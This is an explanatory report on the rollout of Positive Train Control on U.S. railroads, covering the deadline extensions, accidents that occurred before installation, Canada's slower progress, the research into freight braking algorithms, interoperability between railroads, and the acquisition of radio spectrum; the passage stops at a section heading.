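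Much of this evidence comes from interviews with railroads, which faced fines for missing the deadline and so had a reason to blame others. Still, the FRA's own review times support their complaint about the agency. GAO also criticized the FRA's monitoring because the annual reports the FRA collected lacked the detail needed to track each railroad's progress. The FRA did not create a task force to collect better data until May 2015, seven months before the deadline.

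### The extension to 2018, and then 2020

The FRA warned Congress in August 2012 that most railroads would miss the deadline. It asked for authority to set new dates for individual railroads, and GAO supported the idea. Congress considered extensions in 2012 but did not pass one.

By September 2015, 27 of the 29 railroads in GAO's review wanted more time. The four largest freight railroads all preferred a single new deadline for everyone. One of them and the Association of American Railroads argued that finishing early could put a freight railroad at a disadvantage, because early problems with PTC might reduce the number of trains it could run. Some supporters of separate deadlines worried that a general extension would let slower companies delay further. Several railroads said their schedules would stay the same whatever Congress did.

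On October 29, 2015, two months before the deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018 for every railroad. A railroad could get up to two more years if, by then, it had

- installed all its PTC hardware;
- acquired the radio frequencies it needed;
- begun trial operation in regular service on at least part of its network;
- obtained the FRA's approval for a revised schedule.

The FRA had to grant the extra time to any railroad that met the conditions. At the end of 2018, four railroads reported that they had finished, and the agency had approved extensions for 36 others. Railroads had installed all the equipment by then, but many were still testing it. The extension thus gave the whole industry more time but included a check on each company's work, which the 2008 deadline had lacked. Fines probably had less influence, since the FRA imposed nearly $400,000 in total from 2017 to mid-2019,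 while the industry was spending billions on PTC.

In August 2019, on the 50th anniversary of the Darien collision, NTSB member Jennifer Homendy called for "no more extensions, no more excuses, and no more delays", Metro Magazine reported. Congress did not extend the deadline again. According to Progressive Railroading's *FRA* (2020), the 41 railroads then subject to the law finished implementing positive train control days before the end of 2020.

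### Accidents during the wait

Between the law's passage in 2008 and September 2018, the NTSB investigated 22 accidents that PTC could have prevented. Four well-known ones show that a train could crash even with some protective equipment or a nearly complete system.

In December 2013, a Metro-North commuter train in the Bronx entered a curve at 82 miles per hour, where the limit was 30, and derailed, killing four passengers. The line had cab signals and automatic train control, but Metro-North had set up the system only to keep trains apart, so it did not enforce the curve's speed limit. Amtrak and other commuter railroads in the region had systems that would have slowed the train. The FRA ordered Metro-North to add speed control and, until it did, to put a second crew member in the cab at certain places.

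In May 2015, an Amtrak train in Philadelphia took a curve at 106 miles per hour, more than twice the limit of 50, and derailed, killing eight passengers. The NTSB found that radio calls about a nearby train hit by projectiles had distracted the engineer, who probably thought the train had already passed the curve. PTC was not yet operating there, and Amtrak had decided after a risk analysis not to install the older automatic train control on that stretch. Amtrak later put PTC into service on all the track it owns between Washington and Boston.

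In December 2017, an Amtrak train derailed on a new route in DuPont, Washington, killing three passengers and injuring 57 passengers and crew. The regional transit agency that owned the track was still installing PTC and had not switched it on. KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*, an Associated Press story published that week, noted that railroads were still opening new high-speed routes without PTC. The delay here is harder to excuse than delay on an old line, because the route could have opened later.

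In February 2018, an Amtrak train ran into a stationary freight train on CSX-owned track in Cayce, South Carolina. PTC was being installed there too, but it was not working yet.

### Was the deadline impossible, or did the railroads start late?

There is good evidence that the freight railroads could not have met the 2015 deadline. They had seven years to develop a new system, test it and install it across the country. The FRA did not issue its first final rule until January 2010, and then took nearly 18 months to approve the railroads' development plans. Amtrak had needed five years to go from a 1996 demonstration on a single Michigan line to regular service there. BNSF missed the deadline despite its head start.

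There is also good evidence that railroads should have started sooner. The NTSB had been asking for automatic train control for decades, and the industry had tested radio-based systems since the 1980s. The largest freight railroads told GAO that funding was not delaying installation. The Congressional Research Service noted that neither Metrolink nor Metro-North had fully installed older signal technology that could also have reduced the risk of accidents like those at Chatsworth and in the Bronx. That technology would not have met all of the 2008 law's requirements, but railroads could have used it without waiting for I-ETMS.

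The two explanations are compatible. By October 2008 it was probably too late to finish a national I-ETMS network by 2015, partly because railroads and the FRA had spent the previous decades on trials without committing to a common system. BNSF's experience suggests that one company could not have solved this by starting early, since BNSF relied on the same unfinished server as the others. The 2015 deadline was more realistic for small networks with other systems. Of the five railroads that still expected to meet it in 2015, four were not using I-ETMS, and one of them gave that as a reason it would be on time.

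In 2013, with the original deadline still in force, the three largest freight railroads other than BNSF were already planning to finish in 2017 or later. The law may have been useful despite the missed deadline, because without it these railroads might not have set a completion date at all.

### Canada without a mandate

Canadian National and Canadian Pacific met the American deadline on a combined 5,225 miles of their U.S. track. In Canada, where no law required PTC, they did little to extend it, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation R22-04*.

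In 2000, after two trains collided in British Columbia, the Canadian board asked for extra protection against missed signals. Like the NTSB, it can only make recommendations. In 2013 it asked for automatic controls, beginning on high-speed lines, and in 2022 it extended the request to all major routes for dangerous goods. By its count, such a system might have prevented 80 of the accidents and other incidents it had investigated since 1990.

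Transport Canada, the responsible department, set up a working group with the railroads and unions in 2014. In 2022 it announced that the riskiest lines must have automatic protection by 2030. It then began developing a method for ranking lines by risk, under which medium-risk lines would get only a system that assists the driver and the safest would keep their existing rules. In March 2025 the board noted that the method was still unfinished. The department has argued that the technology is complex and expensive and that different companies' systems must work together. American railroads had the same problems, but by the end of 2020 they had a working system that Canada could have adopted.

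In November 2023 a BNSF freight train lost its PTC protection when it crossed from the United States into British Columbia. It later passed a stop signal at 34 miles per hour and hit the side of another train. BNSF has since voluntarily installed PTC on its main line in the province.

In March 2024 a commuter train leaving a station in Burlington, Ontario, passed a stop signal and entered a track where another train was approaching. The crews stopped the two trains about 549 feet apart, with more than 400 passengers aboard. The engineer had been dealing with an equipment problem and the conductor had been looking at a tablet, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Near-collision between commuter trains in Burlington, Ontario, highlights need for physical defences* (2026).

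The Safety Mag's *'Canada's railways remain vulnerable' says TSB* reported that the Transportation Safety Board had separately called for immediate interim measures, because the full system was many years away even in the best case. In June 2026 the board rated the government's response to its 2022 recommendation "Unsatisfactory". Transport Canada planned to propose regulations in 2026 or 2027, and the board did not expect a meaningful reduction in risk before 2030.

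## Locating a train and calculating when to brake it

PTC depends on its onboard computer accurately predicting a train's stopping distance. If the computer underestimates the distance, the train may run past a red signal, and if it overestimates, PTC may stop a train whose engineer was about to brake anyway. Early systems overestimated far more often than they underestimated, and by 2009 the FRA was paying for research into better predictions.

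### From position to braking

Before a trip, the back office sends the locomotive a description of its train. This typically covers the train's weight and length, the number of axles, how many cars are loaded or empty, and where the locomotives are in the train (Pate, Anaya and Brosseau, 2019, *Freight Train Positive Train Control Braking Enforcement Algorithm Research and Testing*).

The computer then locates the train by combining satellite positioning with a tachometer, which measures how fast the wheels turn. Brosseau, Moore Ede and colleagues (2013), in *Development of an Operationally Efficient PTC Braking Enforcement Algorithm for Freight Trains*, used test data from one experimental system to estimate the errors in position and speed. The error in the reported position of the front of the train had a standard deviation of 3.6 feet, so about two-thirds of readings fell within that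 distance of the true position. The error in speed had a standard deviation of 0.16 mph.

A position error of a few feet along the track hardly matters, because a train may need a mile to stop. A sideways error can matter more, since parallel tracks may be less than 15 feet apart and one may have a green signal while the other has a red one. A train can change tracks only at a switch, so once the computer has the correct starting track, it can work out the current one from the switch positions that trackside units report.

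The computer looks up that position in a track database stored on the locomotive, which contains grades, curves, speed limits and survey points about every 30 feet along the center of the track. Signal and switch states, movement authorities and temporary speed limits arrive by radio, for which the railroads first had to secure frequencies and agree on message formats. The computer uses this information to find the next place where the train must stop or slow down, known as the target.

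To predict where the train will stop, the computer adds up the forces on it from the brakes, the slope and rolling resistance. It calculates the train's speed and position a moment later, and repeats the calculation until the speed reaches zero. It then adds a safety margin, called the target offset. An onboard display shows the engineer the target, and an audible warning sounds if the train gets close without slowing enough. If the engineer still does not act, PTC applies the brakes while the predicted stopping point, including the margin, is still just short of the target.

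Since the crew cannot cancel the braking, the train has to come to a full stop. It then has to wait while the locomotive's compressor refills the brake system with air, which takes much longer than releasing the brakes. An unneeded stop can also delay the trains behind.

### Why a freight train's stopping distance is uncertain

Freight trains use air brakes. A pipe running the length of the train normally holds air at about 90 pounds per square inch (psi). When the engineer or PTC lets air out at the front, the falling pressure causes a valve on each car to send air from the car's own reservoir into its brake cylinder. The cylinder presses the brake shoes against the wheels.

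The drop in pressure takes time to travel back through the train. Brosseau and colleagues ran simulations of trains with identical cars and fitted a formula to the time before the whole train is braking fully:

time in seconds = 13 + 0.01179 × length + 0.000000256 × length², with length in feet

This gives about 51 seconds for a 3,000-foot train and 93 seconds for a 6,000-foot one. The front cars start braking much sooner than the rear ones. Locomotives in the middle or at the rear, an arrangement called distributed power, shorten the delay by letting air out at several points. Transportation Today's *FRA releases research reports on train length* describes later tests in which longer trains responded slightly more slowly and distributed power helped long trains brake better.

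Length and grade both had large effects in stops that Brosseau and colleagues measured on a test track. All the cars were loaded.

| Train | Speed | Average stopping distance on level track | Average stopping distance on a downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cars | 30 mph | 1,515 feet | 3,322 feet |
| 90 cars | About 30 mph | 2,409 feet | 3,622 feet |

When the researchers ran the same stop six times with the 90-car train on level track, the standard deviation was only 10 feet. A particular freight train is therefore quite predictable, but the onboard computer has difficulty predicting its stops because it has only a rough description of the train.

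Brake equipment, for example, differs between cars. Some cars have a device that reduces braking when the car is empty, so that the wheels do not lock and slide. The device lets designers give the car stronger brakes for when it is loaded. In an example from Pate and colleagues, a loaded 286,000-pound car has 31,460 pounds of brake force with the device and 22,800 without it. When the car is empty, it has 15,730 pounds with the device and still 22,800 without it.

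The standard train description did not list which cars had the device. To be safe, designers had to assume brake forces near the lower figure for both loaded and empty cars, so they underestimated the braking force of many trains.

The weight used in the calculation can also be wrong, because railroads have accurate figures for coal trains but often not for trains carrying shipping containers. Brake shoes wear, and their grip varies with the weather and the temperature of the wheels. During a trip, a crew may also turn off faulty brakes on up to 15 percent of the cars. Brosseau and colleagues identified 28 factors that could affect stopping distance and varied 22 in their simulations, after finding that the other six made little difference.

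### A stop from 50 mph

A simplified example shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose a train is traveling at 50 mph (22.35 meters per second) on level track. It continues at full speed for 15 seconds, which stands in for the gradual buildup of braking along a fairly short train, and then slows at a constant rate:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

For a train with typical brakes, which slows by 0.15 meters per second every second, this is

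(22.35 × 15) + 22.35² ÷ (2 × 0.15) = 2,000.3 meters

| Brakes | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Distance short of the target if PTC allows for weak brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.12 m/s² | 2,416.6 m | 0 m |
| Typical | 0.15 m/s² | 2,000.3 m | 416.3 m |
| Strong | 0.18 m/s² | 1,722.8 m | 693.8 m |

If PTC cannot distinguish these trains and must stop all of them in time, it has to start braking each one 2,416.6 meters before the target. The typical train then stops about 416 meters (1,366 feet) short of the target. If PTC instead starts braking at the right point for the typical train, the train with weak brakes runs past the target by the same distance.

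A good engineer on a typical train could start braking well after PTC's braking point and still stop safely, but PTC will have intervened by then. To avoid that, the engineer has to slow down earlier than a safe stop requires.

### The 99.5 percent objective

No system can guarantee that every train will stop in time, so designers need to specify how often trains must do so. The North American Joint PTC program, the Illinois trial that began in 1998, required trains to stop short of the target point 99.9995 percent of the time. Brosseau and colleagues, who worked for the FRA's contractor, Transportation Technology Center, Inc., found little record of where that number came from and no statistical justification for it. They recommended 99.5 percent, which allows 1,000 times as many failures.

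They based this on how rarely PTC should have to brake. In 2007 and 2008, trains of four large freight railroads passed the end of their movement authority 820 times, and 12 of those violations led to accidents. From a review of 27 accidents involving human error, the researchers estimated that an engineer in this situation would fail to respond to the PTC display 40 percent of the time, and would then also miss the audible warning 20 percent of the time. At the 99.5 percent objective, the calculation for one year is

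- **Violations without PTC:** 820 ÷ 2 = 410
- **Cases in which PTC has to brake:** 410 × 0.4 × 0.2 = about 33
- **Trains that still pass the target:** 33 × 0.005 = about 0.16, or one every six years
- **Accidents:** 0.16 × (12 ÷ 820) = about 0.0024, or one every 417 years

Without PTC, the same railroads had about six such accidents a year. The original objective would have meant one every 416,667 years.

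The 40 and 20 percent estimates are weak because they come from so few accidents, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. Even if engineers ignored every display and warning, the 99.5 percent objective would allow only about one accident every 33 years. The calculation probably also overstates the danger of an overrun, because a train that PTC is already braking should pass the target by much less than a train whose engineer has not noticed the signal.

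A bigger limitation is that the calculation covers only errors in predicting where a train will stop. It leaves out trains on which PTC is not working, and cases where the computer has the wrong speed limit or signal. Those failures could easily happen more often than once every few centuries, so a stricter braking objective would have added little safety.

### Why the first algorithm braked so early

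The researchers tested the Illinois program's braking algorithm on simulated trains of different types, at different speeds and on different grades. They ran each combination many times, randomly changing details such as brake force and weight. They counted a stop as too short if the train stopped more than 500 feet before the target when braking from below 30 mph, or more than 1,200 feet before it when braking from a higher speed.

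The algorithm stopped 99.994 percent of the simulated trains before the target, but 75 percent of them stopped too short. The simulated engineers took no action, and the tests deliberately covered extreme conditions, so the figure does not mean that PTC would interfere with 75 percent of normal trips. In later research for the Federal Railroad Administration, the same contractor weighted each simulated situation using data from railroads so that the results would better reflect actual operations.

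The main problem was that the designers had allowed for the same uncertainty twice. They assumed that only 85 percent of the brakes worked, the legal minimum, although crews rarely turn any off. They also chose pessimistic values for brake force and for the delay along the train. These assumptions already made the predicted distance too long for most trains, and then the algorithm added a target offset:

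offset in feet = 145 + 0.025 × speed + 0.5188 × speed², with speed in mph

At 50 mph, the offset was 1,443 feet, slightly more than the typical train's margin in the example above. It was the same for a short train going uphill as for a long one going downhill, even though the long train's stopping distance is much harder to predict.

### What the improved algorithms changed

The researchers replaced the pessimistic assumptions with average ones and used the offset to account for the uncertainty. To set the new offset, they simulated 100 stops in each of 2,160 situations. Besides speed, the resulting formulas depended on the train's weight and length, the grade and the arrangement of locomotives.

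Engineers often brake lightly at first to feel how a train responds. The new algorithm did something similar during the trip. Whenever the engineer used the air brakes, it measured the pressure change and the slowing, then adjusted its prediction. In a field test with 40 loaded cars at 50 mph, this reduced the average gap between the train and the target from 573 feet to 191, without any offset.

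The four railroads advising the project had the highest hopes for using the emergency brakes as a backup. PTC normally makes one full application of the ordinary brakes, known as a penalty application, so its prediction of the stopping distance has to be right the first time. With a backup, PTC can check whether the train is slowing enough and apply the emergency brakes if it isn't. The penalty application then doesn't have to come early enough to stop the slowest-braking train, because the emergency brakes can stop that train.

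This required PTC to leave some air in the brake pipe. An ordinary penalty application empties the pipe, but an emergency application works through a sudden drop in pressure, so it needs some air left to release. Emergency braking worked reliably at 40 psi in tests on a few trains. The researchers therefore proposed that PTC stop releasing air once the pipe reached 45 psi, which is half the normal pressure and still low enough to apply the ordinary brakes fully. Some railroad staff worried that emergency braking might derail trains, but simulations of the forces between cars did not show an increased risk.

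On downhill track, engineers often control speed with dynamic brakes, which slow a locomotive by using its motors as generators. The old algorithm ignored these brakes and so predicted very long stopping distances, which sometimes forced engineers to use the air brakes unnecessarily. The experimental algorithm accounted for the dynamic brakes and relied on the emergency backup in case they failed.

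Wabtec supplied the onboard equipment for I-ETMS, the system used by the largest freight railroads, and adopted some of these ideas. It improved the offset, added the emergency backup and accounted for distributed power. BNSF and Wabtec also developed a way to calculate brake force in the back office, which had more information about each car.

| Algorithm in 2013 simulations | Stopped before the target | Stopped too short |
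|---|---|---|
| Illinois program | 99.994% | 75.06% |
| Experimental | 98.73% | 9.77% |
| Wabtec, brake force estimated on the locomotive | 99.66% | 40.27% |
| Wabtec, brake force calculated in the back office | 99.03% | 32.31% |

The comparison is not exact because the Illinois results exclude trains of container cars, which that algorithm could not handle. But the improvement also appears within single categories of train. Among trains made up of one type of car, the share that stopped too short fell from 84 percent to 8 percent with the experimental algorithm.

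Only one of the newer versions met the 99.5 percent objective overall, and it also stopped trains too short most often. The experimental algorithm's failures were mostly small. For example, 99.5 percent of container trains stopped either short of the target or less than 31 feet past it. The researchers traced many of the other failures to long trains and to an error in the offset for very short ones.

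The results depend on a computer model of train braking, which the researchers checked against real stops. For a 40-car train at 50 mph, the model predicted a stopping distance of 5,055 feet, and the train stopped in 5,051. The prediction for a 10-car train was 15 percent too high, possibly because one or two unusual cars affect a short train more.

Pate and colleagues reported that a later version of the I-ETMS algorithm met the 99.5 percent objective in simulations. They also compared five ways of estimating brake force in the experimental algorithm. They judged measuring it during the trip the most effective, partly because only that method accounted for the weather, but it requires the engineer to apply the air brakes while the train is moving. Calculating brake force from records of each car type was easier to implement. For trains with one type of car, this method produced fewer stops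 that were too short than measurement did, but it just missed the safety objective, at 99.38 percent.

The braking algorithm for passenger trains needed similar work. Dasher, Anaya and Morrison (2023) tested four changes to it in *I-ETMS™ Positive Train Control Passenger Braking Algorithm Enhancement*, including using more specific information about the cars and measuring the brakes during the trip. All four improved the existing algorithm.

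### Missed stops and unneeded stops

A missed stop, in which a train runs past its target despite PTC, is more dangerous than an unneeded one. Designers should still limit unneeded stops, because trains rarely need PTC to stop them. By the estimate above, PTC on the four railroads would need to make about 33 stops a year for engineers who had missed every warning. Trains approach stop signals under proper control far more often, and a large margin affects many of those approaches too.

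A bigger offset prevents some missed stops but causes more unneeded ones, and a smaller one does the reverse. Better information can reduce both errors because it narrows the range of distances the offset has to cover, which is why the research put so much effort into finding out about each train's brakes. In a field test of Wabtec's algorithm, a 90-car loaded train at 50 mph stopped an average of 1,095 feet before the target when the locomotive estimated brake force itself, and 590 feet before it when the back office supplied the figure.

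A train that slows early also occupies the track for longer, so the trains behind may have to wait. Pate and colleagues wrote that research, testing and early service indicated a significant effect on train performance and track capacity. Their statement is a judgment about the direction of the effect and doesn't measure how many trains a line lost.

Early braking can reduce capacity on lines that use the PTC overlay most railroads installed. Railway Age's *FRA Issues Tech Reports, Research Results* describes another FRA study, in which simulations showed that PTC could raise the maximum use of most routes by about 30 percent on average. But a gain of that kind generally requires trains to run closer together, which that overlay does not allow.

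The evidence is clearer on how PTC affects crews' driving than on what crews think of it. Brosseau and colleagues reported that early systems could warn engineers before they would normally start to brake. Engineers then had to slow down sooner than they had learned to from training and experience, or risk an automatic stop. In Wabtec's field tests, by contrast, PTC never intervened when the engineer was stopping the train normally.

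Problems still appeared in regular service. Pate and colleagues described excessive warnings and unwanted braking on steep grades, even though crews were handling their trains normally as they slowed for a speed limit. PTC also stopped some trains that were creeping toward a signal with only the locomotive's brakes applied. The railroads and Wabtec worked with the researchers to correct these problems.

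Unneeded warnings can reduce safety as well as efficiency, since engineers who hear them on ordinary approaches have less reason to take the next one seriously. The calculation behind the 99.5 percent objective assumed that 20 percent of engineers who had missed the display would also fail to respond to the audible warning. If frequent unneeded warnings raised that share to 40 percent, the expected number of accidents would double.

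## Making every locomotive work on every railroad

A locomotive's computer needs data about the track ahead to calculate when to brake, and in the United States that track often belongs to another company. The seven largest freight railroads own about two-thirds of the country's 140,810 miles of track, according to the Congressional Research Service. They trade the right to run trains over one another's lines because shipments cross from one company's network to another's. Amtrak runs on 21,000 miles of track, and freight railroads own most of it outside the Northeast Corridor between Washington and Boston. In 2013, GAO counted 16 commuter railroads that ran on freight companies' track and 9 that ran on Amtrak's.

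A company that runs trains over another railroad's track is a tenant, and the other railroad is its host. The 2008 law requires a host's PTC system to control both the host's and its tenants' locomotives, "including uninterrupted movements over property boundaries". Without this interoperability, a train would have to change locomotives at the boundary or continue without PTC protection.

### What has to match

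Before a locomotive can obey another company's PTC system, the two companies need to match

- **radio:** the frequencies and the rules for sharing them;
- **message formats:** how each message describes a signal, a speed limit or a movement authority;
- **track data:** an up-to-date copy of the host's track database on the tenant's locomotive;
- **software versions:** programs on the locomotive, at the trackside and in the back office that work together;
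- **security keys:** the codes that let a locomotive read and trust an encrypted message;
- **crew procedures:** how the engineer starts PTC and responds to it under the host's operating rules.

Buying from the same supplier does not guarantee compatible systems. In 2019, GAO found that railroads in the Northeast with the same supplier could be running different versions of its software. Two railroads had also added functions to suit their own operations, and they had to resolve those differences before their trains could cross the boundaries between them.

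### Four freight systems from one supplier

Before 2008, several railroads were developing train control for their own business reasons, without concern for whether it would work on other railroads. BNSF had the Electronic Train Management System (ETMS), an overlay. Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern were each developing ETMS into a more ambitious system that could change how they ran trains, and Norfolk Southern was connecting its version to new dispatching software. CSX had a fourth system. *System Manufacturers* lists Wabtec as the maker of all four, but they were separate products.

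In 1998 the FRA directed Amtrak to install a new train control system on parts of the Northeast Corridor, which Amtrak was upgrading for high-speed trains. In response, Amtrak introduced the Advanced Civil Speed Enforcement System (ACSES) in 2000, according to *Testimony of DJ Stadtler* (2015). Amtrak used yet another design, the Incremental Train Control System, on its line in Michigan.

By 2019 nearly all the railroads subject to the law were installing one of three systems.

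| System | Main users | How it locates a train |
|---|---|---|
| I-ETMS | The large freight railroads and most commuter railroads on their track | Satellite positioning |
| ACSES | Amtrak and commuter railroads in the Northeast | Transponders on the track |
| Enhanced Automatic Train Control (E-ATC) | Some smaller networks | Equipment on the track |

ACSES and E-ATC add the missing PTC functions to older train control equipment. This suited railroads that already had such equipment, but much of the freight network had none.

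The freight railroads had begun working on a common standard before Congress acted. Stagl (2008), in *Four Class Is Forge Pact to Set Standards for PTC Systems*, reported that BNSF, Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern had been negotiating for more than nine months and had settled 95 percent of the agreement before the Chatsworth collision and the new law. The three railroads announced the agreement on October 8, 2008, and CSX joined the next day, according to Railway Gazette.

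The four companies chose radio frequencies around 220 MHz and a common onboard system from Wabtec, with displays that would look the same in every cab. They hired a BNSF subsidiary, Meteor Communications, to develop the radio, and expected the work to take 9 to 12 months.

BNSF gave up some of its lead. Its vice president Mark Schulze said the company had been ready to install ETMS and that the agreement might delay its plans by one or two years. Of the new standard, he said, "There isn't one we can all get and turn on." The companies also badly underestimated the cost. CSX first expected to spend $500 million, about a fifth of its later estimate.

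The agreement probably saved the industry time overall, although it meant that one late component could delay all four companies. If each company had finished its own system first, a locomotive that worked on all four networks would have needed four sets of software, or the companies would have had to replace equipment they had just installed.

### One train across a boundary

When a commuter train continues from its own company's track onto a freight railroad's line, and both use I-ETMS, the two companies must link their back offices before they can begin laboratory or field tests together. Railroads call this linking federation. If the link fails, data from one company's servers may not reach the other company's train.

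Before departure, the locomotive has to store the freight railroad's track data as well as its own company's. If the data is out of date, the computer could calculate the distance to a signal's old location. If the computer's memory is full, it can't store the data.

The locomotive's radio contacts a base station on a channel that all the railroads share, and the base station assigns it a frequency to use in that area. This can fail where too many trains need the same channels. A powerful transmitter on a nearby frequency can also overload the receiver so that it misses a weaker signal.

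Next, the train needs the freight railroad's movement authority and temporary speed limits immediately, because track workers may be just past the boundary. Federal rules require PTC messages sent by radio to be encrypted, so a locomotive with the wrong key can't use even a perfectly received message.

A locomotive may reject or misread the reports from trackside units if its software was written for a different version of them. This is one reason railroads test PTC on each type of locomotive in the field as well as in a laboratory.

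The engineer also has to follow the freight railroad's operating rules. Railroads differ, for example, on when and how a conductor must call out signals. With the common display, the engineer at least does not have to learn a new set of warnings at each boundary.

ACSES relies less on the back office, because the locomotive reads some of its information from transponders on the track. A railroad can also install its own transponders and trackside equipment past the boundary so that the two systems overlap. An industry association told GAO that about 20 boundaries on the Northeast Corridor still needed work in June 2019.

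Where the host and tenant railroads use different systems, either the track or the locomotives need equipment for both. Freight railroads that were tenants on the Northeast Corridor planned to add I-ETMS equipment beside the track so that their locomotives would not need ACSES. Amtrak had to equip about 300 locomotives with I-ETMS to run on freight lines.

### Metrolink's suppliers

Metrolink, the commuter railroad in the Chatsworth collision, shares track with BNSF, Union Pacific and Amtrak. In October 2010 it hired the engineering company Parsons to design and install PTC and make the parts work together. The contract was worth $120 million, according to METRO Magazine's *Parsons wins Metrolink PTC contract* (2010).

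Parsons divided the work among other suppliers. Wabtec (2011) announced a $27 million contract to equip 109 locomotives and cab cars (passenger cars with a driver's compartment). METRO Magazine (2011) reported that ARINC, a technology company, would provide the dispatching system and the back-office server. ARINC was already developing the server technology for three freight railroads under a contract with Wabtec, so Metrolink was buying a component that those larger railroads were also waiting for.

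Metrolink's dispatching system caused some of the worst trouble. Metrolink could not upgrade it to work with PTC, and the company that made it had closed in late 2008. ARINC then missed its deadlines for the replacement. In January 2014 Metrolink gave the work to Wabtec for $6.8 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2014).

Other parts of the railroad had to change too. *Technical and Safety Evaluation of the Southern California Regional Rail Authority Positive Train Control* (Placencia, Franklin and Moore, 2017), a study for the federal transit agency, describes how Metrolink built a new operations center because the old one was inadequate. Metrolink also checked its map of the entire network for accuracy, bought simulators to train engineers, and built a communications network across six counties to connect its trains, signals and dispatchers.

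METRO Magazine reported that Metrolink's first PTC trains in regular service ran between Riverside and Los Angeles on BNSF's track and under BNSF's authority. This let Metrolink begin as a tenant on a line whose owner had more experience. BNSF also helped Metrolink write its safety plan, which was nearly 7,000 pages long.

By June 14, 2015, Metrolink was running PTC in trial service on all 341 miles of its own track, according to *Testimony of Mr. Russell Kerwin* (Kerwin, 2015). Kerwin, who helped manage the project, told Congress that delays in developing the national standard had significantly affected the project's schedule and budget. Metrolink also ran trains on 171 miles of other companies' track, where it expected only to be testing interoperability by the end of the year. BNSF and Union Pacific had announced in 2008 that they would have PTC in the Los Angeles area by 2012.

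The project's budget was $216.4 million, almost as much as Metrolink spent running the railroad in a year. The money came from more than 30 sources, and state and local governments provided about 85 percent of it. Kerwin expected PTC to cost another $4 million to $8 million a year to operate and maintain.

Metrolink had strong reasons to hurry after Chatsworth, and it had experienced freight partners willing to help. It still took almost five years after hiring Parsons to begin trial service on all its own track. Even after that, Placencia and colleagues reported that only about 90 percent of runs with PTC succeeded between June 2015 and February 2017.

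### 38 of 227

The FRA counted 227 pairs of host and tenant railroads that needed interoperable PTC. By March 31, 2019, with 21 months left before the final deadline, the pairs had made uneven progress.

| Progress | Host-tenant pairs |
|---|---|
| Complete | 38 (17%) |
| Testing | 89 |
| Installing equipment | 82 |
| No work reported | 18 |

The 17 percent figure understates the railroads' progress because the FRA counted a pair as complete only when the tenant was using PTC on all of the host's track. Still, the railroads had to complete 189 more pairs, or nine a month, to finish on time.

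Much of this work had to come last because a host could not test a tenant's train on a PTC system that was not yet working. Many railroads installed and tested PTC on most of their own network first. The host and tenant then had to be ready at the same time, and 14 railroads told GAO that scheduling tests with others was slow or difficult. One railroad might finish its field tests in four days, while another needed weeks because it could use the track only at certain times.

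Hosts also had to choose whom to work with first. The largest freight railroads averaged about 18 tenants each, compared with about 3 for commuter railroads. One large freight railroad began with commuter railroads to protect their passengers, then worked with the other large freight companies, and left the smallest railroads for last.

Some problems became obvious only when railroads began combining their systems. The computer on an I-ETMS locomotive did not have enough memory for several large railroads' track data. In March 2019 the computer's supplier delivered an interim fix, seven months late, that let the four largest freight railroads work with one another. The locomotives needed another update before they could store the data of every railroad using I-ETMS.

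This problem was serious in Chicago, where nearly 500 freight trains and more than 700 passenger trains ran each day. One commuter line alternated between its own track and the track of four host railroads. To turn on PTC along the whole line, the line's operator had to coordinate with all four hosts and test each boundary.

In the Northeast, ACSES had no common set of specifications. Several suppliers had adapted it to equipment that the railroads already owned. Amtrak was also using a 2016 FRA grant to develop encryption for the region's ACSES railroads. It had planned to finish in December 2018, but by mid-2019 it expected to finish in January 2020.

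Railroads could probably have done more of this work earlier. GAO noted that a railroad could work on interoperability while still testing its own system, and some did. But railroads that tested with another company too early might have to repeat the tests for each new software version.

### The search for radio frequencies

The large freight railroads started buying radio licenses before the law passed. They formed a company, PTC-220, to acquire frequencies that all of them could use. It bought a set of licenses near 220 MHz in June 2008, according to TMCnet's *Amtrak's PTC 220mHz Spectrum Strategy*. Signals at 220 MHz travel much like the signals around 160 MHz that the railroads already used along almost all their track, so the railroads could put many of the new transmitters on existing towers.

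Congress did not reserve any frequencies for PTC or provide money to buy them, as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) explained in the Benton Institute's *Using Technology to Enhance Rail Safety*. When commuter railroads and Amtrak asked the FCC for help, it told them to buy or lease licenses from companies that already had them.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015) reported that when railroads tried to buy radio frequencies, some license holders were using theirs and would not sell. Others offered terms that the railroads considered unreasonable. Some sales could not be completed because ownership of the license was in dispute in court.

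Metrolink agreed to buy frequencies in 2010 but was still waiting for FCC approval in June 2015. Placencia and colleagues counted more than five years of litigation. Metrolink could run PTC in the meantime only because PTC-220 leased it frequencies for five years.

According to TMCnet, Amtrak asked the FCC in June 2011 to reassign frequencies between 218 and 219 MHz, which Amtrak said were mostly unused. Companies that had bought licenses in that range at auction objected. They argued that the railroads had not properly studied how much capacity they needed or what alternatives they had. They also pointed out that railroads could lease frequencies without the FCC's intervention.

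The railroads replied that license holders could charge them more for a lease than they could charge customers with alternatives, because the railroads had to meet a legal deadline and had chosen radios that worked only in a narrow range of frequencies. Some of the railroads were also public agencies, and the FCC normally gave such agencies frequencies for free.

The crowding in cities turned out to be real, though the license holders were right to ask for evidence. In *PTC-220, LLC, Request for Waiver to Facilitate Deployment of Positive Train Control Systems* (2015), the FCC accepted PTC-220's analysis that freight and commuter railroads in major cities would need all of the company's 220 MHz channels. It raised the power limit on half of the band from 50 watts to 500 and allowed much taller antennas, provided that PTC-220 corrected any interference. Two rural electric companies opposed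 the change.

PTC-220 concluded that it still needed more capacity in busy areas and could not buy enough in the same band, according to the FCC's *PTC-220, LLC, Request for Modification of Rule Waivers to Deploy Railroad Safety Systems* (2023). So it bought frequencies just below 220 MHz, in a band for communicating with ships. The railroads' existing radios could tune to them.

That purchase partly supports both sides. Railroads did eventually get more capacity on the open market, as the license holders had said they could, but it took much longer than the original deadline allowed. A consortium of large freight companies was also better able to wait and pay than a commuter railroad.

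Radios could also interfere with each other. In June 2015 an FCC official told Congress that freight railroads between New Haven and Boston planned to run a different PTC system on the same frequencies as Amtrak's. The overlap could stop one or both systems from working, according to Transport Topics' *Amtrak Anti-Crash System May Malfunction Near Freight Rails*. Filters, directional antennas or more widely separated frequencies can reduce interference between nearby radios.

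### Poles, historic sites and tribal review

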